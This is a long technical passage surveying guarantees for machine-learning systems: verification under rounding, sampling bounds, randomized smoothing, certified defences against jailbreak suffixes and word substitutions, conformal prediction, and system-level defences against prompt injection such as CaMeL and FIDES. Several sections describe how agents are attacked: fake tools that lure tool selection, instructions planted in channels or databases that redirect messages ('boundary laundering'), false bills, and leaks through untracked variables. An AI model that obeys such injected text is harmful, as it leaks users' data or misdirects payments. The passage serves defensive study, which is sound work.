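| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding covered | Covered, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
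| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, characters | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced, characters | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is modest except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have more brightness values, which makes the allowance for rounding large compared with the changes under test. Network size does not explain the exception, because EMNIST-ByClass uses the same architecture.

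Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN is the only other public tool Murray knows of that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. Allowing for rounding lowers ERAN's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's comparison underestimates the rounding that ERAN would have to cover.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding error does not reduce the number of images the method certifies, but in 16-bit arithmetic, which many large models use, the method certifies none. The theory also assumes standard rounding and a plain layered network with simple neurons such as ReLU. Murray checked the theorems with a proof assistant but not the Python program that applies them. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum all assume exact arithmetic, so a high rank in VNN-COMP does not imply that a tool's proofs hold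 for the deployed network.

### The proven property and what users need

Even a proof that covers rounding guarantees only that inputs in D lead to outputs in P. As with certificates from a vote, the answer can be stable but wrong. In Murray's particle physics test, 76.76% of cases passed the standard check for 32-bit rounding, but only 59.13% passed and were correctly classified, so nearly 18% of all cases had a certified wrong answer.

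The set D can leave out most of the changes that users care about. If it allows each brightness value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, it excludes making the whole picture 10 steps brighter. It also excludes moving a picture with a sharp edge sideways by one pixel, since a pixel at the edge may jump from black to white. The set does contain a vast number of faint noise patterns that no camera will ever produce. One traffic sign network in VNN-COMP has an accuracy of 96.45% on German signs, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs. The proofs required by its benchmark cover small pixel changes to German test images, so they would not reveal the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

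Some benchmarks describe more realistic changes, but over tiny ranges. In MetaRoom, a robot's camera turns slightly or moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Covering one centimetre of movement in a single direction would take about 500 such proofs over adjacent ranges, and every further direction multiplies the number. The benchmark also replaces the true set of camera views with a separate range for each pixel. These ranges include every real view, so a proof that covers them is still valid for the real views. However, a verifier may fail to find a proof because the ranges also allow combinations of pixels that no camera position could produce.

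A second neural network can also generate the changes. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier recognises all of them. The proof applies to real handwriting only to the extent that the generator imitates it well. The same problem arises in a benchmark on drone control, where a small network approximates the physics of flight.

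The output condition can also be too weak. For an object detector called YOLO, the VNN-COMP property holds if at least one box in the image still identifies the original object. A detector could satisfy this property while also reporting a pedestrian who is not there, and a car that relied on the detector might brake for no reason.

Proofs come closest to users' needs when a network has few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds instead of small changes to recorded examples. The cersyve benchmark goes further and requires proofs over every state in a bounded region, for control tasks with two to six state variables.

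Properties are much harder to specify for language. The safeNLP benchmark includes a filter that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains the resulting lists of numbers, and ask for a proof that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Testers can measure how often this happens by collecting rewordings from real users. If 20 out of 1,000 fall inside, the proof applies to 2%, and testers need an ordinary test to measure the filter's accuracy on the other 980.

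## Statistical guarantees from sampling

When a model is too large for a verifier, testers can still run it many times and calculate, with a chosen level of confidence such as 95%, how often it could be failing. This requires only the ability to run the model. How far testers can rely on the result depends mainly on which inputs they sampled.

### Bounds on the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and runs are independent. It then gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failure, they can reject every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. At 95% confidence, that leaves

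$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The usual way to calculate these bounds is the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for any number of failures.

Sampling is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. To support a claim that a system meets the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

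The bound also fails if the runs are not independent. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each, and the system always does the same thing on the same task, they have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound is about 10%. Repeating the test until the system passes also invalidates the bound. A system that fails 1% of the time passes a test of 300 runs only 5% of the time, but a developer who repeats the test 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

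Even a correct bound applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. Random runs, like random alterations of an image, will probably miss a very rare failure that an attacker can find and trigger every time.

### How randomized smoothing works

For one kind of attack, testers can get around this problem by adding random noise themselves. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. For each image, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. This noise changes each brightness value by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

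To certify an image, their program takes four steps:

1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent label as its guess.
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From this count, it calculates a lower bound p on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns the label and a radius R. Otherwise it abstains.

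The radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the accuracy-on-the-line plots. No change to the image with an ℓ2 length below R can alter g's label. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "tumour". The lower bound is then about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the radius is 0.64. With only 1,000 copies and the same share of votes, the lower bound would fall to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

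The proof considers every classifier that labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "tumour" and finds the one that is easiest to fool. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the share of "tumour" votes falls from p to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same vote keeps at least as large a share after the same change, so the certificate requires no assumption about how f works internally. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

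The guarantee applies to g, not f, so a hospital that certifies g must also make its diagnoses with g, including the noise and the vote. This creates a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to prevent a diagnosis without causing a wrong one. Within the radius, the correct label keeps a true majority, but the attacker may shrink that majority to 50.1%. A vote among 100 copies cannot reliably detect such a small lead, so the system may abstain.

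### The cost of smoothing

Certifying one image from ImageNet took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics processor. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed. Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, though the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

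Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is about 3.8σ, and with a million it would be about 4.3σ. To get a much larger radius, developers have to increase σ, but then the classifier has to recognise noisier images.

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images because it wasn't trained on any. Developers can train it on noisy images or put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that denoising also causes a shift in the data, because the denoiser misjudges the noise and its output differs from the clean images on which the classifier was trained. They searched for noise that the denoiser handled especially badly and trained the classifier on the denoised images.

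The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each system labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

Earlier work accounts for part of the gain. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised the figure at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by adding adversarial training, and a denoising method by Carlini and colleagues reached 68%. Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the state of the art, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points. At radius 2.0, their lead over Carlini and colleagues' method is one image.

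The denoiser and classifier together have about 640 million parameters, more than four times as many as VGGNet16 from the verification competition, and the certificates cover changes to every pixel. However, clean accuracy is at most 79%, compared with 91% for the best ordinary ImageNet model.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that their method achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and runs up to 494 times as fast on small devices. They run the network once, approximate its response to noise with a linear formula, and draw samples from the approximation. Their confidence bound covers the randomness of those samples. Whether that bound holds for the network itself depends on the approximation's accuracy, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

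Each certificate from the standard method also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 1,000 independent certificates, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 63%. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), which presents a method for certifying that an agent may take an action, reports that per-decision confidence does not hold over a long deployment for this reason. When all the noisy copies agree, reducing each certificate's error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius.

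### Changes inside and outside the radius

With a radius of 0.64, the certificate holds even if an attacker changes one brightness value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. But if the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image equally, it holds only when each value moves by less than half a step. The certificate therefore gives weak protection against faint changes to the whole picture, although it is strong against concentrated changes.

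RobustBench's main rankings use an ℓ∞ limit, which allows such faint changes. A smoothed classifier would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table, to cover every change of up to 4/255 per value in an image of that size.

Comparing the two limits by number alone can therefore mislead. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a smoothed detector of attacks on computer networks. In every comparison, the detector's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was higher than its certified accuracy at the numerically equal ℓ2 radius, by up to 30 points. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check, because the certificate does not cover all the ℓ∞ attacks. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, though others have proved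 limits on what it can achieve. A small ℓ2 radius still does not cover rotations, new scanners or other large changes.

### Certificates against jailbreaks

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, so researchers change characters or words at random instead. SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, targets jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a carefully chosen suffix to a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects the model's replies. Another program judges whether each reply is a successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

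Its original certificate assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The calculation then needs only the probability that enough copies contain k such changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found it false. The attack success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but not to zero. For Llama 2, their fitted curves level off at 1.3% with one way of changing characters and 4.3% with another.

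They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with probability up to ε. If X is the number of suffix characters that change in a copy, the probability α that the attack fails on that copy satisfies

$$\alpha\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X\ge k].$$

In SmoothLLM's worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the method changes 24 characters in each copy. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix in about 98% of copies. If six or more changes to the suffix defeat the attack at least 95% of the time (k = 6, ε = 0.05), the attack fails on at least 93% of copies. By the paper's formula, a majority vote of three copies would then stop it 98.6% of the time, and a vote of the recommended ten copies more than 99.99% of the time.

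That last figure is too optimistic if attacks differ in strength. The formula requires an ε that holds for the particular suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from average success rates over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the time, or that one attack in twenty always survives. In the second case, SmoothLLM would stop 95% of attacks however many copies were included in the vote.

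The certificate covers a suffix in a single message. It assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes and that the attacks survive those changes no better than the ones used to estimate ε. PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in natural language, survives more changes than GCG, a gradient-based attack, and so needs a higher k. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive the random changes could raise ε, and the certificate would no longer hold. In image smoothing, by contrast, the guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill, as long as the change stays within the radius.

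### Certificates against word substitutions

Replacing a single word with a synonym can also change a model's answer. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, give the example of a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delayed flights. A model that classifies the sentence as positive may change its answer when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". Their method is meant to guarantee that the answer stays the same when an attacker replaces up to d words.

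CluCERT first asks a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It makes many versions of the short text, keeping some words at random and replacing the rest with words of similar meaning. It then groups the versions by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a majority vote on the label.

If the short text has n words and each version keeps s of them, the probability that a version keeps at least one of the attacker's d words is

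$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

With two possible labels, the answer is certified when p − γΔ is above 1/2. Here p is the lower bound on the winning label's probability, and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the meaning remains after words are replaced. If n is 20, s is 5 and p is 0.9, the certificate covers one replaced word when γ is 1 and four when γ is 0.5.

CluCERT replaces each discarded word with a similar one, so an attacker who changes "thoughtful" to "polite" can change the replacement too. If CluCERT used blanks instead, the attacker's word would have no influence on the versions that omit it. The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how similar the replacements are, and an attacker may look for words that violate it.

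The certificate applies only to the shortened text. Changing one word in the original might lead the language model to keep different words, which could amount to several changes after shortening. The certificate also does not cover added words, since d counts only replacements. It therefore covers a limited kind of rewording, not jailbreaks in general.

### Testing tool selection with a sampled attacker

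Agents face a different problem when anyone can publish tools for them to use. A search program shortlists tools from a large collection, and the agent chooses one by reading their names and descriptions. An attacker can add a useless tool with an attractive description. In one case, an agent chose a fake tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a real booking tool in nine of ten rounds.

*Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) measures this risk by counting failures. Its framework, ToolCert, draws a user request at random and has a language model invent attacking tools. The language model revises these tools after each choice the agent makes, for up to ten rounds. The agent passes a trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round. ToolCert then applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the share of trials passed.

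The first version of the paper reported a lower bound on the agent's accuracy and described it as a measure of worst-case performance. A later version, which renames the method LLMCert-T, reports an upper bound instead. This matters because a lower bound near zero could result from too few trials, and a high one would hold only against the attacker tested. An upper bound, as in any attack search, also holds for the strongest attacker with the same powers.

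The table below gives the upper bounds for Llama-3.1 8B after ten rounds. In the last column, the attacker revised its tools just as often but without seeing the agent's choices.

| Attacker's method | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant tools that look trustworthy | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Near-copies that crowd real tools off the shortlist | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Tools that need administrator rights | 0.65 | 0.79 |
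| Descriptions that make the agent refuse | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Tools that divert the agent to a related task | 0.75 | 0.89 |

All four agents in the main test, built on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time without an attack. The fall to 0.20 somewhat exaggerates the attack's effect, because the score without an attack measures a single choice, while a trial requires up to ten correct choices in a row. The table gives a fairer comparison because both attackers get ten rounds.

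Putting a correct tool on every shortlist raised the bound for irrelevant tools only to 0.43, so a better search program alone would not be enough. None of five existing defences raised the bound above 0.50 for either of the two strongest attacks. A language model judged which tools were suitable and agreed with human reviewers in 93% of 200 sampled cases. Correcting the cases it wrongly passed would lower the two strongest results by at most 0.05.

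These bounds apply to requests like those in the sample and to an attacker who can add tools but cannot alter existing ones. They give strong evidence that the agents are weak, but a good result could not certify an agent as safe.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about correct answers rather than stable ones. Instead of a single label, the system returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Testers first collect M labelled cases that played no part in training and give each a score for how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. They sort the scores and take as threshold q the one in position

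$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\gamma)\rceil,$$

where γ is now the permitted error rate. With 99 cases and γ = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the system returns every label whose score would be at most q. If q is 0.8, that means every label with a probability of at least 20%. An image with a 95% probability of a tumour gets the single answer "tumour", and an image at 60% gets both answers.

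If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below q. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor model will return larger sets. Like clean accuracy, the 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate for a rare tumour can be much lower.

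Park and colleagues use the same rule to make smoothing faster. They train a second network to predict the result of the noisy vote in one run, then use calibration cases to find how much to subtract from its predictions so that the radius is rarely too large. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing, and the speedup made up for the extra training after about 100,000 queries.

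The faster version of smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over images from the calibration source. In standard smoothing, the defender draws fresh noise for every image, so an attacker can't choose an image on which the calculation is likely to go wrong. In the faster version, if 1% of radii are too large, an attacker who discovers which images they belong to can send only those images.

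### Conformal prediction under shift and attack

Distribution shift breaks the ranking argument because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose 80% of the calibration images come from a new scanner and 20% from an old one. The answer sets contain the truth for 98% of the new scanner's images and 58% of the old one's, or 90% overall. At a second hospital with the opposite mix, the rate falls to 66%, and doctors can't detect the drop from the output.

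Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by counting each calibration case according to how common its type is in the new data:

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

In the example, each image from the old scanner counts four times and each image from the new one counts a quarter. The threshold rises until the weighted share reaches 90%, so the answer sets grow. With 1,000 calibration images, the weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 308 equally weighted images.

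The correction works only if the weights are right and the relation between images and diagnoses is the same at both hospitals. In practice, testers have to estimate the weights, which makes the guarantee approximate. If the second hospital has a scanner that never appears in the calibration data, no weighting can restore the guarantee. If the relation between images and diagnoses has changed, which is called concept shift, testers still need new labels.

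An attacker can break the guarantee without any change in the source of the images, by altering an image until the true label's score rises above q. Robust versions prevent this by raising the threshold in advance by the most that a permitted attack could add to the score. According to Delattre and colleagues, Zargarbashi and colleagues have extended randomized smoothing to conformal prediction. The mathematics of smoothing shows how such a threshold can work. If the score is an average over noisy copies, a change of ℓ2 length ε can raise it from q to at most

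$$q'=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

With q = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the new threshold is 0.91, so the system must include every label with an average probability of at least 9% instead of 20%. The sets then contain the true label at the promised 90% rate even if an attacker alters every image within that limit. This guarantee requires that the original images come from the calibration source and that testers allow for the error in averaging over a finite number of copies. At ε = 0.5, the system must include every label above about 3%. A two-way classifier will then return both labels for many images, which satisfies the guarantee but does not help the doctor. Testers therefore need to report the average set size along with how often the sets contain the true label.

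## Guarantees built into the system around the model

A language model with billions of parameters is far too large for current verification tools, and statistical guarantees depend on which inputs or changes the testers sample. Developers can instead prove limits on what the surrounding program lets the model do. The model proposes an action, such as a payment, and a program with fixed rules carries it out or blocks it. That program can be small enough to analyse, and a proof about it can hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

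*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes this approach as verifying the computations around a language model rather than the model itself. In one experiment, a model proposed file operations, and a program with machine-checked proofs tested each one against written conditions before running it. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, without blocking any legitimate ones. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The program missed the other third because its written conditions had gaps. A proof can guarantee that a program enforces its conditions, but people still have to write conditions that cover every dangerous action.

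### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan:

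1. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the channel. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and fetches the channel's messages. It stores them in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
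4. The interpreter attaches permissions, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that allows or denies the call after checking the tool, its inputs and their capabilities.

If a stranger has written "delete all files" in the channel, the interpreter deletes nothing, because the plan contains no deletion. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text may influence which branch of the plan the interpreter follows but cannot add a new one.

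The stranger could instead write "Bob's new address is" followed by their own address. The quarantined model may then return that address as Bob's, and the unchanged plan would send the message to the stranger. The policy in step 5 can prevent this by requiring that the recipient's address come from the user or a trusted contact list. However, the policy would also block the message if Bob's real address came from the channel, because the channel is untrusted.

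CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it runs. Their program translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model gets the offending path and revises the plan. The diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans.

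### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks without an attack, while the rival defence completed 59. Developers have an interest in their own system doing better, and adapting someone else's system to a benchmark can lower its score.

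In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effects of the fixed plan from those of the security policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with the policy checks off and on. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

| Model and measure | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tasks completed without attack | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
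| GPT-5.2, successful attacks | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, tasks completed without attack | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5, successful attacks | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped about 99% of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of user task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task. The policy checks stopped the five attacks that still succeeded, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. These results may understate the value of the policies, because AgentDojo's standard attacks don't adapt to the defense. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try harder to change values, such as Bob's address, and the policies might then stop many more attacks.

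Two of the five successes came from an unusual plan. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The plan was still fixed in advance, but whoever wrote the file could choose almost any action.

### Tasks and systems outside CaMeL's guarantee

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL cannot help with a task whose steps are in untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions on a web page, the privileged model would have to read the page to write a plan, which CaMeL forbids. The loop in the banking test bypasses this restriction, which removes the protection.

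The guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden a request in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

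The first two agents followed their original plans. But the delegating agent put the summary, with the attacker's text, into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted user request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove it can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, if the agents can pass on tool results freely. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and stops an agent from putting tool results into an instruction.

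They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits each setting's tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases per model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
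| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's fixed attacks without protection, so its row gives no information about CaMeL.

The protection made agents less useful, though the effect was smaller for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average across the five models, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

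Errors in the interpreter can also undermine the guarantee. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. A program can leave a variable unchanged exactly when a customer's balance is high. The unmarked variable then reveals that the balance is high, and the interpreter lets the program email it to an outsider. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used a proof assistant to prove that its tracking has no such gaps. Their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

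### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's capabilities are a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which a program labels data and restricts where it may go. Integrity labels record whether an untrusted person could have written the data, and confidentiality labels record who may read it. When a program combines data, the result carries the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

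*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses these labels without fixing the whole plan in advance. The model chooses one action at a time and reads trusted results directly. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but everything it writes after that counts as untrusted. One policy allows important actions, such as payments, only if the choice of action and its inputs are trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Developers can combine or relax these rules for particular tools.

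FIDES can also have a separate model answer a restricted question about hidden data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little room to insert instructions, so a policy may let the agent act on it. Developers still need to limit the number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack and the number of successful injections in a separate test.

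| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

With policies on, hiding untrusted data raised average completion over the four settings from 42% to 50%. This was still 34 percentage points below the ordinary agent without protection, which averaged 84%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 points.

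Two choices in the test make the zeros less impressive. The researchers labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. In a real company, developers would have to work out which fields a stranger can write to. With policies on, AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful injections against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent. The researchers reviewed and excluded these cases, some because the attacker had changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential.

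### Permitted flow and true content

An information-flow policy controls whether data may reach an action, but it does not check whether the data are true. For example, an attacker can plant an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES would then send that summary to the right person without violating its policy.

Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built exploited this gap. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. Paying the false bill was still the kind of action the user had requested. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation contained the same case, but CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model.

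A stricter policy can block payments based on untrusted files, but it also stops the agent from paying genuine bills. Genuine and fake bills get the same label because they arrive the same way. To tell them apart, the system needs other evidence, such as a purchase order or the bank's records.

### Voting with a corruption budget

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, designed a certifier that compares such evidence. The language model reads each document separately and extracts the payee, amount and account. An ordinary program then compares the extracted values and either approves the payment or abstains.

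The certificate depends on a corruption budget k, the largest number of sources that an attacker is assumed to control. Those sources may lie in any way and coordinate their lies, while all the others report the true value. Suppose N independent sources report the payee. The true payee then has at least N − k votes, and a false one has at most k. The certifier approves a value if it has at least N − k votes and no other value does. A false value cannot reach that threshold as long as

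$$N>2k.$$

If an attacker can corrupt at most one of three sources, the true payee wins by at least 2 to 1. With only two sources, one corrupted source can produce a tie. The invoice might name Acme and the purchase order Apex, and the documents would look the same whichever was false. Any certifier that approved a payment would be wrong in one of those two cases, so a safe certifier has to abstain. Tolerating two corrupted sources takes at least five sources in total, and tolerating three takes at least seven.

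This condition is easier to meet than the one for models trained on separate shards of data, where the winner had to lead by at least 2k + 1 votes. Those models can disagree even when they are honest, because they make mistakes, but the proof here assumes that honest sources always agree, so every dissenting vote must come from the attacker. With five sources and a budget of two, a vote of 3 to 2 is enough.

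Pandey and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. If N is greater than 2k, the certifier returns the true value despite the attack. If the certifier instead requires all sources to agree, it won't return a wrong value as long as at least one source is honest. However, a single dishonest source can then block every approval, which an attacker could exploit to delay payments.

Not every part of a payment has several sources. The certifier uses a vote for the payee, but compares the amount with what the buyer authorised, plus a tolerance. The account number usually comes from the invoice alone, so the certifier accepts it only if it matches the payee's name at the bank and is on the company's list of previously approved accounts. The guarantee for the account rests on the assumption that the attacker cannot change the bank's records or the company's list.

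### Counting copies as one source

An attacker may be able to change several sources at once if the sources copy from one another. Suppose an agent checks whether a company is under sanctions before paying it. The United Nations lists the company, and countries A and B have copied the UN listing into their own sanctions lists. The United States has listed the company independently.

| Listing | Organisations that could each remove it |
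|---|---|
| United Nations | United Nations |
| Country A | Country A, United Nations |
| Country B | Country B, United Nations |
| United States | United States |

An attacker who controls the UN list can remove the first three listings, so they count as one source. The US listing is unaffected and makes two. Pandey and colleagues define this count as the size of the minimum hitting set, the smallest group of organisations that includes at least one from every row:

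$$m=\min\{|X| : X\cap D_i\ne\varnothing\ \text{for every listing } i\},$$

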